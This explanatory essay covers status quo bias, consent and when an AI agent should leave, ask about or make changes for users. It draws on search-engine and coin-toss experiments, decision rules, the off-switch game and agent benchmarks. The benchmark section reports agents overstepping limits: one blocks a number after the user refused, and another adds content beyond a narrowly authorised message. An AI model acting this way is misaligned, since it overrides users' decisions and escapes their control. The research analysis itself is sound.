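An agent that cancels a user's subscription or changes their supplier can later find out whether they regret it. Regret is useful evidence because the user has by then tried both arrangements, whereas someone who has had only one supplier has to guess what another would be like.

People are biased judges of their own changes, though. They get used to what they have, so a user who seems content with a new arrangement might have been equally content with the old one. They may also judge a loss more harshly if they caused it by acting. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes *omission bias* as preferring a harmful outcome that results from doing nothing to a less harmful one that results from acting. Someone who looks back with this bias might regret losing £200 by switching more than losing £300 by staying.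 People who stay also seldom learn what they missed, so they have less to regret.

Researchers can allow for some of this by pushing randomly chosen people to change, then comparing them with similar people who got no push.

### Google users who tried Bing

Google handles about 90% of the world's web searches. Its users may prefer it, may never have thought about the search engine their browser came with, or may misjudge the alternatives. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested these explanations on American desktop users in spring 2024. They analyzed 1,461 people who spent two months with a browser extension installed that showed the researchers which search engine they used. At the start, 96% used Google.

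The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. The "active choice" group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and then got help setting it. The "switch bonus" group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make the same active choice. The "default change" group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and then received no further instructions. The control group only learned how to change their bookmarks.

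| Group of Google users | Bing's share of their searches afterwards |
|---|---|
| Control | 1% |
| Asked to choose | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked to choose | 22% |
| Offered money to make Bing the default for two days, then left alone | 40% |

Asking people to choose had almost no effect, and only 1.2% picked Bing. Nobody in this group could overlook the question, and switching took very little effort, so an adviser could reasonably have concluded that nearly all of them preferred Google.

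Of the Google users offered $10 to try Bing, 58% switched, and 33% of those kept it after two weeks, when they had to choose again without payment. Even if nobody who refused the money would have liked Bing, about 19 in every 100 Google users would have preferred it after two weeks of use, compared with about 1 in 100 who said they preferred it when asked beforehand.

Many Google users had underestimated Bing. Among those who stayed with it after the two weeks and answered an exit survey, 66% said it was better than they had expected. The researchers also secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page for some users, which lowered ratings of Bing's links by slightly more than ordinary use had raised them. Google users had apparently expected Bing's normal results to be almost as bad as the same results in reverse order.

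In the same survey, 57% said they had got used to Bing, so adaptation may also have contributed. The few Bing users in the experiment provide a rough check. The researchers offered 33 of them $10 to use Google for two weeks and asked another 32 to choose a search engine straight away. Afterwards, Google had 16% of searches in the group offered money and 18% in the other group. If two weeks of use were enough to attach people to a search engine, the group offered money should have used Google more. But both groups were tiny, and Bing users probably knew Google already, so they had less to get used to.

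The default change group shows how little an agent can infer from inaction if it never asks again. In this group, 81% accepted the money, and two months later Bing still had 46% of their searches. The British officials who hoped to count switch-backs would have taken this to mean that nearly half now preferred Bing. But when the researchers asked people why they still used Bing, only 38% said they wanted to, while 42% said they had forgotten to change back or found it too much effort.

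Comparing the groups suggests a similar conclusion. Bing's share was 40% where the researchers didn't ask people again and 22% where they did, so perhaps 18 of every 40 people still using Bing would have gone back if asked. That estimate may be too high, because more people in the default change group had tried Bing, and some of them would have liked it.

### How much of Google's share is preference

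Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model much like the earlier one of attention and switching cost, but allowed for mistaken beliefs about a search engine the person has not used. They estimate that 34% of people never reconsider their default and that the switching cost is close to zero. The table shows the results of removing different frictions from a simulated American desktop market in which Google and Bing were the only choices.

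| Simulated change | Google's share | Average gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | $0 |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch without effort | 89.1% | $5.47 |
| Everyone knows how good both search engines are | 79.7% | $0.32 |
| Both | 75.8% | $5.92 |

If everyone were attentive and well informed, Google's share would fall from 89 percent to about 76 percent. Correcting mistaken beliefs alone would remove 9 of those 13 points. The other 4 would disappear only if people were also attentive, because someone who would like Bing but never thinks about search engines stays with Google. Making people attentive without correcting their beliefs would slightly raise Google's share, because Microsoft's Edge browser starts with Bing and some inattentive Edge users would rather have Google.

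Attention and effortless switching alone produce 92% of the total gain, nearly all of it for people on Edge, who gain an average of about $42 a year. Trying Bing changed many people's answers, but Google users who discover that they prefer it gain much less, because most of them were close to indifferent. Before trying Bing, the median Chrome user would have wanted $3.20 to use it for two weeks, and afterwards $2.99.

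The experiment has some limits. The participants were paid survey-takers who were younger and better educated than Americans in general. The model also assumes that two weeks are enough to learn everything relevant about a search engine. Three of the researchers had previously worked at Microsoft Research, and another has been a litigation consultant for Google.

### Letting a coin decide

People can easily go back to an old search engine, but not to an old job or partner. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Levitt (2020) studied people struggling with decisions such as whether to leave a job or partner. He set up a website and publicised it through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, other websites and the press. Visitors picked a question, said how likely they were to make the change, and tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant leaving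 things as they were for at least that long.

Over about a year from January 2013, the website recorded 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job and 1,686 about breaking up with a partner. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later, as well as friends or relatives some of them had named.

Many participants followed the coin. After two months, people who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. For important decisions, the difference was 11 points. People had made fewer changes by two months than they had predicted, but this shortfall was gone by six months. Some of the early inaction was evidently delay rather than a decision to stay.

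Because the coin was random, Levitt could estimate how the change affected people whose decision depended on the toss:

effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

For important decisions, his six-month results imply that people who got heads were about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale. They were also 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change. Dividing 0.24 by 0.112 gives an effect of making the change of about 2.2 points, with a plausible range from 0.9 to 3.4. He found no clear effect on happiness at two months, or at either point for less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair.

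After two months, Levitt also asked people whether they would make the same decision again. Those the coin had pushed to change were more likely to say yes, for both important and minor decisions. But the minor changes had not made them measurably happier, so a lack of regret doesn't show that a change did someone much good.

People may persuade themselves that a difficult change was right. Levitt checked for this by comparing participants' reports with their friends' reports, and the friends also rated people who had changed as happier. He had too few reports from friends to repeat the estimate based on the coin toss, so the check covered only the simple comparison between people who changed and people who didn't.

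Levitt also suggests that people may have followed the coin because they expected to feel less regret if they didn't make the decision themselves. If so, a user who doesn't regret a change may feel that way partly because an agent made the decision.

The participants were an unusual group who tended to be young, male, highly educated and fond of Freakonomics, and who were willing to let a coin influence a major decision. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from Oxford University Press, Levitt says that people who cannot decide should choose the change. That may be good advice for someone who has agonised for months over leaving a job, but it doesn't follow that an agent should switch the electricity tariff of a household that has never thought about it.

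Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the project ended before some people's second survey was due. The friends' reports suggest that people who had followed the coin were more likely to reply. For important decisions at six months, Levitt calculates that this difference in response rates accounts for 25–30% of the coin's apparent effect on what people did.

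The happiness estimate would be less reliable if happy people who got heads, or unhappy people who got tails, were especially likely to reply. Levitt found no sign of this, but for important decisions at six months he could check only 478 cases. If uneven replies raised average happiness after heads by just 0.1 points, dividing by 0.112 would add 0.9 points to the estimated effect. The estimate would also be too high if getting tails disappointed people who had hoped for a reason to leave. The study is decent evidence that some undecided people wait too long, but much weaker evidence that changing makes them two points happier.

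### The reversal test

An agent can't randomise a single user's life, but it can ask questions that help show whether the user objects to a particular change or to changing at all. Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they propose the reversal test to detect it. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would too. If they say yes, they should be able to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Few points on a scale are better than their neighbours, so without such a reason it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them.

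Bostrom and Ord developed the test for debates about enhancing human intelligence, but say it can also apply to personal decisions. One of their examples of possible status quo bias is a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other respondents had. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and 5.8% preferred the more reliable one.

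Suppose a household has five power cuts a year and refuses to pay £60 more to have only one. An agent could ask whether the household would accept nine cuts to save £60. If the household refuses that too, it should have some reason for thinking five is about right, especially if it never chose that number.

The household may have a good reason. Four extra power cuts could spoil a freezer full of food, while four fewer would save only some inconvenience. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain the best level. A household that has tried different levels and settled on one can also answer the question easily.

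*Transition costs* are another possible reason. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might be right not to adopt the metric system, even though it is better, because switching would cost so much. Similarly, the household may have bought a generator that would be wasted if the supply became reliable. Risk can also justify staying, but only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains.

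Bostrom and Ord propose a *double reversal test* to take account of these replies. Suppose worn-out power lines are about to increase a household's power cuts from five a year to nine, and the household agrees to pay £60 a year to keep them at five. Later the company repairs the lines, so the household will have one cut a year if it keeps paying and five if it stops. If it would keep paying, having one cut instead of five is worth £60 a year to it, even though it originally refused that offer.

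They argue that this second answer already takes transition costs and risk into account. That is not always true. The household may have refused the original offer to avoid an afternoon of paperwork, and by the time the company repaired the lines, it had already done that paperwork. Its two answers would then be consistent, and the agent could still learn from them that the household wanted a more reliable supply and that the paperwork was the obstacle.

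Attachment is harder to dismiss. In one experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. About half should have preferred the other gift, but roughly 90% kept the one they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have become fond of their gifts, which need not be irrational. They set such feelings aside because they are interested in ethical judgements, which should not just depend on what the person judging happens to like.

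An agent acting for one user has to consider what that user likes. If a customer is fond of a familiar supplier, leaving it is a real loss. But the students had owned their gifts for only a short time, so a customer who switches might soon become just as fond of the new supplier.

The reversal test is also of little use when the options don't lie on a scale. Bing, for example, has no opposite to ask about, but a person who rejects it can still try it.

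### When to offer a trial

An agent learns more from a trial than from a question when the user doesn't know what the alternative is like and can find out quickly. Google users who had to choose could only guess what Bing was like, and many changed their minds after using it for two weeks. Bing users seemed to know Google well, so asking them and having them try it gave almost the same result. An agent could therefore start by asking whether the user has used the alternative before.

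The trial has to last long enough for the user to experience what matters. Someone who tries a new home insurer for two weeks learns almost nothing about how it handles claims. In Levitt's study, the gains from important changes were clear at six months but not at two, so someone who judged a new job after two months might have given up on it too soon.

A trial also requires that the user can go back without losing anything. If a user would lose an old £14 subscription rate by cancelling, the agent can't offer a trial period without the subscription unless the provider allows a pause. A homeowner can't try a new mortgage for two weeks and then return to the old one.

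At the end of the trial, the agent should ask the user to choose again. When Allcott and colleagues simulated making Bing the default in every browser, the average user lost $73 a year, largely because inattentive people who strongly preferred Google never switched back. When the simulation also required users to choose a search engine after two weeks, the average loss became a gain of six cents.

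The gain is so small partly because a trial is a nuisance for people who already have what they like. Even when offered $25 to use Bing for two weeks, Google users made about a quarter of their searches on Google. Some of the people who refused may have been as wrong about Bing as those who tried it, but to find out, an agent would have to make them use Bing for two weeks against their wishes.

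## What an agent may infer, and when to leave, ask or act

Watching people stay put rarely reveals why. In the cases so far, researchers learned about the cause only when something else changed, such as the saving on offer, the effort involved or the result of doing nothing.

| Case | What changed | What it revealed about inaction | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to British energy customers | Whether customers got an easy offer, and whose name was on it | About 24 in 100 were staying because of something the best letters changed | Why roughly 70 in 100 still stayed |
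| British opt-out plan | Nothing, because the government paused the trial before it began | No result | How many silent customers would have approved |
| Medicare drug plans | Which plan people drew, and whether inaction kept or moved them | Most accepted either result, even when it cost them a lot | Whether they never looked or found choosing too hard |
| Workplace pensions | Whether new staff started in or out, or had to answer | Nearly half of those who hadn't joined would have done so if they'd had to answer | What people who follow any default want |
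| Danish mortgages | The gain from refinancing, as rates fell | In a typical quarter, 87% of borrowers did not consider it | Whether some had looked and distrusted the offer |
| Home and motor insurance | Whether insurers could charge loyal customers more | Very little, since about as many people left as before | Why customers stayed |
| Subscriptions | Whether a new bank card made inaction end the subscription | Monthly departures rose from about 2 in 100 to 8 | How many of those who left had missed the email |
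| Search engines | Whether Google users chose before or after trying Bing | Many had underestimated Bing | How far they had simply got used to it |
| Coin tosses | Whether a coin told undecided people to change | Some had probably waited too long | Whether this applies to people who were never undecided |

The most informative studies, such as those of Medicare and subscriptions, covered cases where the result of doing nothing changed. A price change reveals less, because people who never look can't respond to it. An agent can't randomly assign its user a different default, but it can check what the user did when a card expired or a fixed deal ended.

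### Signs of preference and signs of friction

A switch-back is the best sign of preference, because the user has tried both arrangements and made an effort to return to the old one. The agent should still ask what went wrong. The absence of a switch-back is very weak evidence of preference, as the Medicare reassignments showed.

A refusal is also strong evidence if the user knew what they were refusing. The energy customers who looked up a supplier's ratings and then turned it down had a reason that an agent should respect, whereas Google users who rejected Bing without having used it were mostly guessing.

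A recent active choice is good evidence of what the user wanted at the time, but it goes out of date. In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), 19 computer scientists used an AI research assistant for five weeks and chose which steps it should take, such as adding a section on datasets. From 8,103 of these choices, the researchers found that a user's past selections helped AI models predict new ones more than the user's stated preferences or published papers did. But in a follow-up, users disagreed with some of their earlier selections because their goals had changed.

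Signs of friction are mostly reasons to ignore a person's inaction, and are weaker evidence that the person wants a change. If someone else assigned the status quo, the agent has no initial choice by the user to go on. If the user never opened the letter or logged in, their silence was almost certainly not a decision, but they might have decided to stay if they had read it. Some subscribers left when their cards changed and staying took effort. This is moderate evidence that friction had kept them from leaving earlier, but some people who lapse have only missed a message.

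### When the present state is evidence

People's surroundings can reveal what they want, because people have usually arranged them. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built an algorithm on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The vase is intact even though Alice has been moving around the room, so the robot can infer that she has been taking care not to break it.

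The algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences, θ, and asks how likely each was to produce the state the robot finds, *s*₀:

P(*s*₀ | θ) = the total probability, if Alice wanted θ, of all the past sequences of events that end in *s*₀

It then chooses the preferences that make the present state most likely. In small simulated worlds, the robot avoided the vase. It also picked apples after finding two in a basket, and put a battery in a toy train after finding the train running and one battery missing. With simpler methods that penalised every change, the robot also avoided the vase but never picked the apples.

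*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the same inference in terms of a choice among all the states a person could have reached. Its example is an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet.

If a supplier had rolled a household onto an energy tariff, this kind of algorithm would wrongly attribute the supplier's choice to the household, because it assumes that the person's own actions produced the present state. Shah and colleagues describe the opposite error as a limitation: the algorithm would fail to infer that people want oxygen in the air, because they didn't put it there.

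Another of their limitations is that the robot learned nothing about the vase, and broke it, when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The same limitation applies to a household that has never seen a rival offer, because it has had no occasion to refuse one.

The mistake gets worse when the algorithm assumes that Alice has been acting for longer. An intact vase then becomes stronger evidence that she cares about vases, and two apples become evidence that she doesn't care much about apples, since she could have picked many more. The same reasoning would suggest that a household with a ten-year-old tariff is attached to its supplier and indifferent to saving money, even if nobody there had looked at the tariff in that time.

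In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. If the robot assumes the shopper saw both, it infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

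Their model gives the chance that a person picks option *c* from the set *C* of options they considered:

P(*c*) = e^(β × value of *c*) ÷ the sum of e^(β × value) over every option in *C*

A higher β means fewer mistakes. If a household has considered only its present tariff, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the probability of staying is 1 whatever the household wants, and staying is no evidence of its preference. If an agent starts with a 30% estimate that the household prefers its tariff, but wrongly assumes that the household compared two tariffs and had a 95% chance of picking the one it liked better, a single stay would raise the agent's estimate to 89%.

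In their simulations, such mistakes often made no difference to what the robot did. The worst results came when the person had missed the best option and considered some the robot didn't know about. In extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of the truth.

### A rule for leaving, asking or changing

After weighing these signs, an agent still has to choose among its four options. Let *p* be the chance that the user prefers the change, *G* the gain if they do and *L* the loss if they don't. Users who want the change reply to a question with probability *r*, and users who don't want it veto an announced change with probability *v*. A message takes *k* of the user's time and attention.

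The table uses *G* = £260, *L* = £150, *r* = 0.3, *v* = 0.5 and *k* = £5.

| Option | Expected value | When *p* = 0.7 | When *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0 | £0 | £0 |
| Ask | *rpG* − *k* | £50 | £18 |
| Change with notice | *pG* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)*L* − *k* | £155 | £21 |
| Change without asking | *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* | £137 | −£27 |

One good piece of evidence can move a user from the third column to the fourth. For example, the agent might discover that the user compared tariffs last month and kept their present one. If 55% of people who prefer their present tariff would do that, but only 10% of people who would prefer the new one, *p* falls from 70% to 30%.

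With these figures, the agent should leave things alone when *p* is below about 6%, ask when it is between 6% and 29%, and make the change and notify the user when it is between 29% and 93%. Above 93%, it should make the change without notice, because a notice would prevent too few mistakes to justify sending it.

The rule assumes that people who reply or veto know what they want, and that nobody vetoes a change they would like. It treats all mistakes as equally bad and gives the agent only one attempt. It also assigns zero value to leaving things alone, although an agent that waits may make a better decision later. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which describes a similar choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, includes this "option value of silence" in the comparison.

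The results depend heavily on *v*, which the agent will seldom know. If only 5% of people who disliked the change vetoed it, which the American evidence suggests is possible, changing with notice at *p* = 0.3 would lose about £27, the same as changing without asking. Asking would then be the best option.

Making it easier to reply also makes asking more useful. At *p* = 0.3, asking becomes better than giving notice once about a third of the people who want the change reply. If a wrong change would cost more than about £850, perhaps because the user would lose stored photographs, asking is better than giving notice even at *p* = 0.7.

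*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to a robot that has failed at a task and can either try a repair or ask a person for help first. The penalty is 3 units for asking and 10 for a wrong repair. A robot that diagnoses 40% of failures correctly expects to lose 7.0 units by acting and 5.4 by asking, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy it should act. The break-even point is 59%, but it drops to 24% if the penalty for asking is 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. The calculation uses the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that is bad at diagnosis should ask even about a failure that a better one could identify. The person in this model may give an unhelpful or wrong answer but always responds, which makes asking more attractive than it would be with a typical energy customer.

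### What the sum leaves out

At *p* = 0.3, giving notice is worth only about £2 more per user than asking. Out of 1,000 users, asking moves 90, all of whom have agreed, while giving notice moves 650, of whom 350 would rather have stayed. The extra £2,100 comes to £6 for each person moved against their wishes. If being moved against their wishes harms each of them by more than £6 beyond the £150 loss already counted, the agent should ask. Even when the total is positive, the agent may not have permission to make the change.

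The agent's income can distort its choice. If it earns £40 per switch and *p* = 0.3, it makes an average of £3.60 per user by asking and £26 by giving notice. This gives the company that runs the agent a strong reason to overestimate *p* and to assume that people who object will say so.

An AI system can also make the same mistake about everyone. Suppose it estimates *p* at 35% for each of 10,000 similar users when the true figure is 20%. It will choose to give notice, which will cost them about £130,000 in total, when asking would have gained them about £106,000. Among human advisers, some would probably guess too low and others too high. A shared shock, like the jump in energy prices in 2021, can also cause losses for many users at once, even if the agent is right about what they want.

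The rule also ignores people's attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with another that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but hardly anyone would regard them as equivalent. Changing without asking at *p* = 0.7 is also a gamble. It has an expected value of £137 but a 30% chance of losing £150, and a cautious user might prefer a certain £100.

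Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this. An agent can be a proxy that copies its user's attitude to risk, or an off-the-shelf tool whose developer sets its limits. A proxy can adapt better to differences between people, but it has to learn their attitudes, and what people choose in hypothetical gambles is a poor guide to what they choose in real life. Someone who has never chosen an energy tariff also gives the agent little behaviour to learn from.

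### Deferring to a user who may not answer

AI safety researchers argue that an agent should let the user decide whenever it is unsure what the user wants. Their argument comes from *assistance games*, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes as games in which a human and a robot both pursue the human's objective, but only the human knows that objective at the start.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a simple version. A robot can take an action, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, which the robot doesn't know. A rational human allows the action only if *U* is positive, so the options are worth:

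acting = the average of *U*

switching off = 0

waiting = the average of *U*, counting every negative *U* as zero

Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. With the earlier figures and *p* = 0.7, acting is worth £137 and waiting is worth £182, because the human prevents every £150 loss. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even when it is fairly confident that the action is good.

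The argument depends on the human's response being related to the value of the action. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only £68.50, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

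gain from waiting = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here *s* is how much the chance of permission rises, on average, as *U* increases, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. A more uncertain robot has more reason to wait. If the human's response does not depend on *U*, *s* is zero and the robot has no reason to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

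The human in this game always does one thing or the other, but a real user may never see the message, so the agent's designer has to decide what silence will do. If silence stops the change, waiting becomes the "ask" option in the earlier table, and if silence lets it go ahead, waiting becomes "change with notice". If every user responded, both would be worth £182 at *p* = 0.7, before the cost of the message. At a 30% reply rate, asking is worth about £50, and an agent that only maximises expected value would make the change instead. Asking is better only when at least 78% of users who want the change reply.

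Medicare members hardly responded to the stakes, so *s* was probably close to zero for them. An agent that modelled them accurately would therefore see little reason to consult them, even though they had a lot to lose from its mistakes. The theorem shows that deferring is sensible when users pay attention, but it gives little protection to users who don't.

The agent can avoid making this worse by not counting silence as an answer. If people who want the change and people who don't are equally likely to reply, silence leaves *p* unchanged. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a framework for how AI systems learn from people, notes that systems can interpret a lack of feedback as "silent agreement". It recommends considering how often a user volunteers feedback. If someone rarely comments, their silence is weak evidence and a complaint is strong evidence.

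### Whether AI agents know when to ask

Recent AI agents are much better at carrying out a task than at noticing what they don't know about the user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on a simulated iPhone containing 3,051 past events from a fictional user's life. Each of the 130 requests left something out. An agent told to book "my usual restaurant" could find the restaurant in past reservations, but had to ask a simulated user for the time and the number of guests.

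The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. No agent asked for more than about 44% of the details that only the user knew. In one case, an agent that had to book a round trip without being told the dates left the app's pre-filled dates in place, never treating them as something to decide. An agent that is supposed to keep people from passively accepting defaults can therefore do the same thing itself. In other cases, the agent noticed that information was missing and guessed.

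Telling agents to clear up uncertainties before starting helped, but it also led them to ask more unnecessary questions. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for 85% of the details it needed, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%, but the share of its questions that were useful fell from 60% to 43%. Seeing more of the user's history helped agents infer habits but not recognise what the history left out. As Qwen3.8-27B saw more history, the share of details known only to the user that it asked for fell from 34% to 21%. Watching a user closely may therefore make an agent less likely to ask when it should.

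Agents also tend to do too much when nobody has asked them for anything. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models access to simulated email, calendars and other records in 400 scenarios. The models could stay silent, alert the user, prepare an action or carry it out. Twenty people judged 8,000 of the responses and accepted 72.9% of those from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Across all the models, 61% of the rejected responses came too early or went too far.

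Intervening more often didn't reliably help. At the same points in the same scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its acceptance rate was 15 points lower. Checking the records seemed to help. People accepted 59% of alerts when the model had read relevant files or data, compared with 41% when it hadn't. Permission could be very narrow. In one scenario, the user had authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Claude Opus 5.5 read that restriction but added a name, a place and a request, and the judge rejected the message as excessive.

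Pei and colleagues built the scenarios themselves, and their judges had similar backgrounds, so the rates may differ in everyday use. But the agents asked too few questions in one test and took too much initiative in the other, and both results are consistent with the same weakness of acting on a guess.

A user's refusal doesn't always stop an agent. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) describes one that received a text from "Bob" with a new phone number and asked the user whether to act. The user said no. The agent then decided the message was spam and blocked the number. An agent that does this reduces *v* in the decision rule to zero, however carefully users object.

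Silence can also mean that the agent spoke too soon. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), simulated users could accept a suggestion, reject it or look for more information first. Depending on the model, 62% to 80% of outcomes were still unresolved when the simulation ran out of turns. For example, a user who had seen only the first line of an email might ignore a proposal to schedule a meeting until they had read the rest.

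Other tests show how badly agents can misread past behaviour. In *HABIT-Bench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) created histories for 114 fictional users and wrote 3,328 four-choice questions about what an agent should do next. Wrong answers included following an outdated habit, applying a habit in the wrong context, and treating a suggestion the user had never accepted as the user's decision. The best memory system scored 33.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

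Finding the right records was only part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the relevant evidence, one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, still scored only 39% to 58%, depending on the subject. It scored at least 98% when they told it the user's current habit and the required action. They did not test the strongest models available, which might do better, but the results suggest that a longer memory alone won't enable an agent to tell which past choices still count.

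In an example from *HabitusMem* (2026), a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. Agents that rely on fragments of the user's history order the wrong wine or none at all. An agent can also misread a past purchase, since a gift for a friend reveals little about the buyer's own taste. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, warns that an agent may gradually come to treat a stored liking for fast checkout as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

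One remedy is to be stricter about what counts as a preference. *MAESTRO* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a cinema-booking assistant that records what users say they want but does not infer a preference from a selection alone. In an experiment with 33 people, final bookings made with this assistant left fewer of the users' firm requirements unmet than those made with an ordinary one. The assistant also rearranged the options on screen, so the stricter memory may explain only part of the improvement.

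An agent can also learn how often a user wants it to ask. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users with different preferences, including some who wanted to confirm every step and others who found this annoying. Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience, although AI models did the scoring. In the decision rule, *k* therefore varies between users, and an agent that assumes £5 for everyone will ask some people too often and others too rarely.

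## Paternalism and consent: who may authorise a change

An agent may be right that a change would benefit its user and still have no permission to make it. It may also have permission for a change that saves nothing, as when a customer tells it to move to a more expensive supplier because a friend works there. The decision rule in the previous section weighs gains against losses, so it helps to judge whether a change would benefit the user, but not whether the agent has permission to make it.

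Suppose a household lets an agent read its electricity bills and compare tariffs, but has never said whether the agent may switch supplier. Over six months the agent has sent three notices about a tariff that would save £260 a year, and nobody has replied. Based on similar users, the agent estimates a 70% chance that the household would prefer the new tariff.

### What makes a change paternalistic

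Philosophers often define *paternalism*, following Gerald Dworkin, as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, to make them better off. If the agent switched the household for the household's own good, the switch would meet all three conditions. Sending a fourth notice would not be paternalistic in this sense, because it would not interfere with the household's liberty or autonomy. A switch made to earn commission would not be paternalistic either, but only because the agent would be acting from a worse motive than the household's good.

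Some paternalism overrides a person's aims, and some serves those aims by means the person did not choose. If the household wants cheap electricity and doesn't care who sells it, switching supplier serves its aim. If it would rather keep a supplier that answers the phone than save £260, the same switch replaces its judgement about what matters with the agent's. That is harder to justify, but the agent is guessing at the household's aims, so it can't be sure which kind of paternalism it is practising. Deciding for oneself can also be an aim. Someone who wants to pay less may still want to see the new supplier's name before the switch.

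### When somebody has to set a default

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler gave the best-known defence of mild paternalism in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003). They describe a cafeteria manager who must put some dish first, knowing that customers take more of whatever they see first. No order is neutral, and it would be odd to choose one at random or the one that does most harm. The manager may as well choose the order that leaves customers better off, as long as every dish stays within reach. In *Nudge* (2008), they add that customers should be better off "as judged by themselves".

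The household's present tariff is also a default that somebody set, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. A regulator that must decide what happens when a fixed deal ends is in much the same position as the cafeteria manager, so by the same argument it has good reason to choose a cheap tariff that customers can easily leave.

Thaler and Sunstein's argument justifies much less for the agent than for the cafeteria manager. The manager has to put some food first and already has authority over the counter, whereas the agent can leave the contract as it is and has no authority to change it. The agent does have to decide which tariff to list first in a notice and whether the box for automatic switching starts unticked. Their advice is sensible for choices like these, but it doesn't follow that the agent may sign a contract in somebody else's name.

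Easy exit may also protect this household less than hoped. People who ignore three notices could well ignore a fourth telling them how to go back, just as hardly any of the reassigned Medicare members returned to their old plans. Thaler and Sunstein could reply that the household has been just as slow to leave its expensive tariff. That is a good reason to doubt that the household approves of the old tariff, but doesn't show that it has agreed to a new one.

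### Whether there is a true preference to find

The phrase "as judged by themselves" assumes that people have one settled judgement. When people's choices depend on how the options are presented, many behavioural economists try to work out what they would choose with full information, attention and self-control. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this "preference purification" in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They object that it presupposes a rational chooser inside each person, whose stable preferences psychological errors hide, and that psychology gives little reason to believe such a chooser exists.

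They also use the example of a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. Even if this customer had a perfect memory, faultless reasoning and complete self-control, seeing the cake first might still make it more tempting, and wanting what looks tempting is not an error of logic. Removing every mistake may therefore still leave two conflicting preferences, with nothing to show which is the true one.

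If they are right, the agent's 70% may not measure a settled preference. The household may have no view about tariffs until somebody asks, and its answer may depend on whether the agent offers to "save £260" or to "leave the supplier you've had for ten years". Similarly, some people in the search engine experiment may have come to prefer Bing only by using it.

Sugden's alternative in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people, without trying to work out what they would want if they were more rational. Here, that means keeping the offer open, reducing the switch to a single tap, and leaving the decision to the household.

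This view is most persuasive when people have to weigh unlike things, such as price against familiarity, and less persuasive when they have simply made a mistake. Many British customers wrongly believe that they are on a fixed tariff, and we can identify that mistake without a theory of the inner self. The agent should tell the household if it has made it. Opportunities also do little for people who never take them up. If the household does nothing for another year, it will be £260 poorer, even though it could have acted at any time.

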